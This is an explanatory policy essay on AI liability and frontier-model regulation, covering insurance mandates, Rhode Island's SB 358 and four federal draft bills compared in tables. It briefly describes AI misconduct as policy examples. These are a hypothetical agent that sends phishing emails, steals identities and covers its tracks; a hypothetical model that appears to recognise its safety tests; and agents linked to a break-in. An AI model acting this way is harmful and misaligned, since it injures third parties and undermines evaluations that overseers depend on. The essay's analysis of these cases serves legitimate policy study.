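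Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections and conditions outweigh this effect. He favours requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. He would not let a developer insure only with its own subsidiary, because the developer would then be judging its own risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, though the company did not fund the research.

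He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires it, because ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Insurers have also been retreating from smaller AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI. Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophe could exceed the whole insurance industry's capacity suggests that private cover for the worst cases will not be available soon. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that the insurance available will influence how much liability it is reasonable to impose.

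A law that required $100 billion of insurance coverage today would therefore probably amount to a ban. A smaller requirement could still be worthwhile because it would compensate victims of ordinary accidents and give insurers a reason to start collecting the evidence they lack.

### Rhode Island's narrower bill

Weil also helped design a bill that needs no estimate of catastrophic risk. Senator Victoria Gu introduced SB 358 in Rhode Island in February 2025, and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored a House version. In *The case for AI liability* (2025), Weil explains the bill with the example of a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to identify any precaution the developer should have taken, so they could go uncompensated.

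The House text, Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would make the developer pay however careful it had been. Victims would have to show that the model caused their injury and that the model's conduct would have been negligent, an intentional wrong or a crime if an adult human had done it. They would also have to show that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. The bill covered injuries to people other than the user, from models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train.

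Many crimes and intentional wrongs depend on a state of mind, and it is doubtful whether an AI system has one. The bill would therefore create a rebuttable presumption. If a person who acted as the model did would have intended to deceive, the court would presume that the model also intended to deceive. The developer could try to disprove that, but not by arguing that AI systems are incapable of intentions.

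A developer would have two defences. It could show that the model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job, or that the model fell short of the user's expectations but did nothing that would be wrongful if a person did it. The second defence would cover a coding assistant that writes a slow program.

The evidence for such a case is much easier to find than an estimate of *N*. The agent's emails and activity logs would show what it did, and courts have long experience deciding whether a person who did the same would be liable. Ramakrishnan proposes something similar within negligence law, where a jury could infer that the developer had been careless if the agent did something that would be seriously unlawful for a human to do.

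Because it is so simple, the bill leaves out the largest risks. It has no special punitive damages and no insurance requirement, so a developer would still pay nothing for a disaster that it narrowly avoided. The bill also would not cover a terrorist's use of a model to make a weapon, because the terrorist would have intended the harm.

A Senate committee held SB 358 for further study in March 2025, and it did not become law. In February 2026, Carson and three colleagues introduced a new version in the House, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). It covers AI systems of any size and protects users as well as bystanders, but it also lets the two defences block claims under existing law. Victims can currently sue a developer for negligence over its own poor testing. Under the new bill, the developer could defeat that suit if its chatbot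 had behaved as carefully as a competent human.

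## Federal bills on frontier models in late 2026

Rhode Island's bill would let developers release any model but make them pay for some of the harm it caused. Congress is considering proposals that would also let the federal government stop a release. By early December 2026 there were three: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft, which leaked in October. None of the four is law. All call for someone outside the company to examine the most capable models, but they differ on what happens if the examination is inconclusive.

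### The four texts

FRONTIER began as a bipartisan bill. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. It used a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, like the state laws. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and some incidents would count even if they harmed nobody, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains.

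The largest developers would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department licenses. According to the policy blog Policy Gradients, the IVO would judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, while auditors would check whether the developer followed it. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model, including one used only inside the company, but only to deal with an imminent catastrophic risk.

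Trahan released a summary of her revised version on November 19, Targeted News Service reported. Obernolte has not formally joined it. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier models, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

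Schiff introduced the MONITOR bill on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a licence to release an advanced model, and the regulator would rely on independent verification organisations for the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Since the suspension of Claude Fable 5, developers have had good reason to clear a model with officials before release, even though no statute requires it.

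SAFE AI goes furthest. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, proposes civil penalties and emergency power over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". In the discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

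The draft would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to limit how fast their models gain capabilities, or how many resources they put into developing them. Officials could enforce a limit on resources by checking records of computing power. A limit on how fast capabilities grow would need a measure that companies and officials both accept.

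Anthropic's spokesperson said its draft bill requires developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit the models to independent evaluation and keep them secure (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). But the evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

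Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. In June the Commerce Department took two models offline with a letter. Under the draft, it would have had to persuade a judge first. The criticism is fair, but the June order rested on doubtful legal grounds, so the department's current power may be weaker than it looked.

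The table compares the four texts. "Open" marks points that Hashim and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle, and "July" marks terms of the first FRONTIER bill that the revision may have changed. The entries on burden of proof are inferences from who would need permission from whom.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (discussion draft) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ calculations (July) | Advanced models; threshold open | Frontier models; threshold open | The most powerful models; threshold open |
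| Who tests | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators | The developer, then unlicensed outside evaluators |
| Evidence required | Safety framework, model reports and incident reports (July) | Enough for approval; details open | Results that meet government standards | Published test results and an outside evaluation |
| Burden of proof | Government, to block | Developer, to release | Developer, to meet the standards; government, for an emergency order | Government, to block |
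| How sure the decider must be | Imminent catastrophic risk (July) | Open | Unacceptable danger; "serious and immediate danger" in an emergency | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| How fast it must act | Open | Open | Open | At the pace of a court case |
| Review | Open | Open | "Due process"; details open | A court decides before any block |
| Liability | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (July) | Open | Civil penalties, and damages for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Open |

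Existing law would fill some of the gaps. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a company can normally ask a court to overturn an agency's final decision. If Congress requires a formal hearing, the side that wants an order usually has the burden of proof, and the Supreme Court held in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) that it must show its case is "more likely than not" true. In such a hearing, a developer seeking approval under MONITOR would have to show that it qualified, while officials would have to justify suspending a model already on sale. Congress can write different rules, and agencies decide many cases without a formal hearing.

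If a developer sued over a refusal, the court would also defer to the agency. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes scientific predictions at the edge of current knowledge. Under MONITOR or SAFE AI, a court could therefore uphold a refusal based on weak evidence if officials had explained it properly. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would weigh that evidence directly, and the government would probably lose.

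In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. FRONTIER does not meet the first request, and the leaked version of Anthropic's draft does not meet the third. A separate Senate draft would not have met the third either, because it combined a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

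### One model under the four texts

Suppose a developer has finished a model that may be able to shut down a city's water supply. It never did so in tests on a simulated utility, but it seems to have recognised that some of these were tests. Experts estimate a 1% chance, with a plausible range from 0.1% to 4%, that releasing it would lead to $20 billion of harm within a year. Three more months of testing would cost $100 million in lost benefits and would reveal any danger in time to fix it.

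By the experts' best estimate, waiting would cost $100 million and prevent $200 million of expected harm. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%. The experts' estimates of that chance range from well below 0.5% to well above it, so reasonable people could disagree about whether to wait.

Under FRONTIER, the company would probably release the model. A verifier would examine its safety framework, but there is no federal standard that the model could fail, and officials would struggle to call a 1% chance over a year an imminent catastrophe. The verifier could still delay the release by finding the framework inadequate. The company would also break its own commitment by releasing the model if its framework forbids release until it has ruled out this kind of attack.

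Under MONITOR, the regulator would probably withhold approval in inconclusive cases and ask for better tests. But if the final text set a deadline and made approval automatic when officials missed it, as the 1938 drug law did, an overworked regulator might approve such cases by not getting to them in time.

Under SAFE AI, the Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would start only 18 months after the bill became law. Until then, the company could release the model unless officials judged the danger serious and immediate. If the bill passed in mid-2027, its main rules would not apply until about the end of 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

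Once the standards are in force, the outcome depends on their wording. A standard that required the developer to show a risk below 0.5% would stop the model, but one that required the model to pass a list of tests would let it through, because it never completed the attack. SAFE AI's evaluators would also reach the model earlier than MONITOR's verifiers, because the company would need the evaluators' tests before its own staff could use the model.

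Under Anthropic's draft, the company would release the model unless the government won in court. However, "imminent" may be less demanding than it sounds. A federal waste law lets courts act against waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment". In *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006), a case about mercury in a river, an appeals court required only a reasonable prospect of serious harm, as long as the threat was near-term. A judge who read an AI statute this way could find that a small chance of disaster was enough, because an attacker could use the model on the day of release. But the waste law includes the word "may", and a judge would have less latitude to read an AI statute this way without it.

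| Text | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Released | The verifier rejects the safety framework |
| MONITOR | Delayed | Silence counts as approval after a deadline (open) |
| SAFE AI, first 18 months | Released | Officials treat the 1% chance as a serious and immediate danger |
| SAFE AI, later | Delayed | The standard asks only for passed tests (open) |
| Anthropic's draft | Released | A judge reads "imminent" broadly |

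None of the bills clearly supports permanently blocking the model's release on this evidence. If the extra tests showed that the model could carry out the attack, MONITOR and SAFE AI would give officials a straightforward reason to refuse release until the developer fixed it. Under the other two bills, the government would still have to argue that the catastrophe was imminent.

If the company released the model and the disaster happened, SAFE AI's liability rule would help only third parties harmed by a model's unintended actions. The rule would apply if an agent attacked the utility while doing an unrelated job, but not if a criminal told the model to attack, because the criminal would have intended the result. Rhode Island's bill has the same gap. The gap is important here because the experts' 1% could consist mostly of deliberate misuse.

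### Government evaluators or private verifiers

MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave testing to private bodies, while SAFE AI would give it to government staff. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece about the June draft that became FRONTIER, makes the main argument for private verifiers. It argues against having Congress simply pay CAISI to run the tests, because "the tests don't exist yet." Several competing verifiers could try different methods, and the regulator could adopt the best.

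Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, similarly wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", according to Capitol Releases. This could work well for common failures such as unreliable business software, but it works badly for catastrophes, which are too rare to judge verifiers by. If one release in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, a verifier that approved 30 models without examining them would have a 97% chance of a clean record.

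The July version of FRONTIER would also have given licensed verifiers broad immunity in court, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, according to PolicyRisk. A verifier that carelessly passed a dangerous model would mainly have risked losing its licence. Some protection is reasonable, since one catastrophe could bankrupt a small testing firm and few firms would enter the business without protection. But immunity this broad would have left it almost entirely to the officials who grant licences to make sure verifiers did good work.

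A private verifier's independence depends heavily on who chooses and pays it. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

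Letting developers shop around for a verifier can be a problem even if every verifier is honest. If each of five verifiers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, a developer that must use the one officials assign has a 10% chance of getting the model passed. If the developer can try all five and show officials only the best result, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The July bill provided for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to check auditors' independence every year. Assigning verifiers by lottery and requiring them to send every result to the regulator would address the problem more directly.

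Part of the case for government evaluators is that there are few frontier models to evaluate. In a commentary on one proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier labs and argues that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. If five companies each released six models a year and a review took one team four weeks, three teams could handle all 30. SAFE AI would need more people because it would add tests before internal use. Four weeks is also too short for a study like the eight-week laboratory trial with novices.

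The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to pass an assessment can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. With too few testers, officials must either delay safe models or approve some models without testing them properly. Private verifiers would reduce the government's workload but not eliminate it, because officials would still have to check the verifiers.

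Government evaluators also answer to politicians. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year made outsiders wonder whether officials had applied the same standard to Anthropic's rivals, and evaluators inside a company could face the same suspicion. Published standards would help under either system. Government testing seems the better choice for the few dangers that could kill many people, if Congress pays for the staff. Private verifiers make more sense for the many ordinary risks, where results accumulate quickly enough to expose a bad verifier.

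### The White House Accord's auditors

Six companies have agreed to outside audits without a law requiring them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire auditors and set up internal safety teams by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the task force that set the deadline, the Super Intelligence Force, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

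The companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. Internal controls are a company's own procedures, such as who can approve a release and who reviews the logs. Checking them is useful, because a good procedure might have alerted someone to the signs of trouble that OpenAI's agents left in the months before the Hugging Face break-in. But such an audit can't establish whether a model is dangerous. Even if an auditor confirmed that the developer of the hypothetical model had run every test it promised, the results would be just as inconclusive.

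The Accord's auditors therefore resemble the July bill's compliance auditors more than the bill's verifiers, and the companies hire them, as the Gujarat factories hired theirs. ARI and its allies had warned earlier in September that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow. The arrangement's advantage is that the auditors should be at work long before any federal bill takes effect. Their reports could also serve as evidence later if a court orders a company to hand them over.

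### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

Congress could also give developers that pass an outside review a safe harbour from liability. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) makes a general case for such protection. Courts make mistakes, and a careful company that expects to be wrongly blamed may abandon a product that would have benefited many people. A regulator can reduce this fear by gathering information before the product goes on sale and setting a standard in advance. Compliance should either rule out liability or reduce the damages, depending on how good that information is.

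For example, a careful developer might expect a $15 million profit from a model that would bring other people $100 million of benefits. The model also has a 5% chance of doing $1 billion of harm, an expected loss of $50 million, so releasing it would bring society a net expected gain of $65 million. But if courts wrongly hold careful developers liable after 40% of such accidents, the developer expects to pay $20 million, which is more than its profit, and it cancels the release. With a safe harbour from liability, it would release the model.

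The calculation changes when certifiers make mistakes too. A careless developer's model might offer the same benefits but have a 50% chance of doing the harm, so releasing it would cost society $385 million on average. Even if courts held careless developers liable after only one accident in ten, the expected damages of $50 million would keep the model off the market. A certificate that ruled out liability would remove that deterrent. If careful and careless developers are equally common and every careful one gets a certificate, the safe harbour does more good than harm only if certifiers turn away at least 83% of the careless ones. Nobody has shown that current tests of frontier models are that reliable.

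Shavell, by contrast, would not let compliance block a negligence claim. The disagreement is mostly about whether regulators or courts have better evidence. A court sees what went wrong and can read internal emails, but it may blame a careful company because the injury is vivid, as the *Riegel* majority feared.

The policy analyst Dean Ball applied the idea to AI in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his proposal, a government body would license private regulators, and developers could voluntarily seek certification from one. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of a model. It would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and a private regulator that ignored violations could lose its licence. The protection would give developers a reason to accept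 outside scrutiny, and private regulators could update their standards faster than Congress could amend a statute.

Its weakness is that a certificate could end a lawsuit before anyone learns that the test behind it was poor. If a case ends at the start, the victims never reach discovery, and documents like the Vioxx memo may stay hidden. In the chatbot cases, a certifier in 2024 might well have relied on the single-message tests that GPT-4o passed perfectly. A safe harbour based on those tests might have ended the Raines' case before anyone could ask what OpenAI knew about the model's weakness in longer conversations.

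Ball's exceptions for deceit and gross negligence help less than they seem to, because a family usually needs internal documents to prove either one. His limit to misuse also leaves much room to argue over what counts as misuse, as the Raines' dispute with OpenAI shows.

Competition among private regulators would make the problem worse if developers preferred the most lenient one. The Institute for Security and Technology favours liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour, arguing that liability would give a developer's other obligations consequences. It adds that the framework it reviewed stated this only as a principle and left the workable standard for later.

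Congress could keep much of the benefit by narrowing the protection. A certificate could create a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care, while leaving discovery open. It could cover only the dangers the certifier tested for, so a good result in biology would not protect a company from a claim about self-harm. It could also expire when the developer changes the model or learns that the test missed something.

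Reducing damages, the milder remedy in Schwartzstein and Shleifer's theory, depends much less on good tests. In the example above, a 30% cut for certified developers would lower the careful developer's expected payments from $20 million to $14 million, just below its profit, so it would release the model. A careless developer certified by mistake would still expect to pay $35 million, even if courts held it liable after only one accident in ten, so it would not release its model.
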